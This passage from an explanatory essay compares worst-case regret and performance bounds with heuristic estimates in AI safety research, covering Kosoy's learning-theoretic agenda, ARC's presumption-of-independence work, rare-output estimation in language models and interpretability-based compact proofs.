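Some researchers value bounds for reasons other than the numbers they give. *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018) sets out a program to develop a mathematical theory of AI alignment, with regret bounds as a central tool. Regret is how much worse an agent does than the best policy for its environment. Trying to prove a regret bound can show whether a safety requirement is achievable and which assumptions it needs.

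For example, suppose an agent has to choose between two identical doors, one of which leads to a cost of 1 at every later step. Without more information, any algorithm will choose wrongly at least half the time under some arrangement of the doors. At γ = 0.995, its expected regret in that case is about 100. In Kosoy's work on delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can therefore hand some decisions to an advisor who can avoid such traps. The conclusion that safe exploration needs outside information doesn't depend on any constant, so it can guide the design of a system. A safety board would still need other evidence about the particular robot it is assessing.

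The nonprofit Alignment Research Center looks for good estimates instead of worst-case proofs. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study heuristic arguments, which treat quantities as unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, a worst-case proof can show only that both fail at most 1% of the time. A heuristic argument would give an estimate of 0.01%, the product of the two rates, and this estimate would rise if someone noticed that both safeguards rely on the same sensor. Dalrymple and colleagues also multiply failure rates for redundant components, but only if the failures are independent.

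We could apply the same idea to the surrogate error. The CPO proof assumes the worst possible shift in visits. In a heuristic argument, we would start by assuming that the shift is unrelated to the advantages, which gives an estimated error of zero. We would then look for reasons to revise that estimate. The pit example provides an obvious reason, because the action with the high advantage also takes the agent out of the pit. This kind of estimate could be far more accurate than the CPO bound for an ordinary update, but it could also be badly wrong if nobody thought of the locked gate.

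The approach could eventually help with rare catastrophes. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to appear in ordinary random samples. On small language models, importance sampling worked better than methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity, and both worked better than ordinary sampling.

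Studying the network itself can also tighten the bound while keeping worst-case proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then compared 102 strategies for proving a lower limit on the networks' accuracy.

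One way to prove such a limit is to run the network on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy but soon becomes impractical, since four numbers between 0 and 63 already allow 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works, and Gross and colleagues found that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent structure. Many may cancel in practice, but a worst-case proof has to add up their largest possible effects. The CPO proof loses precision in a similar way, and it uses no information about how a particular network makes its decisions.
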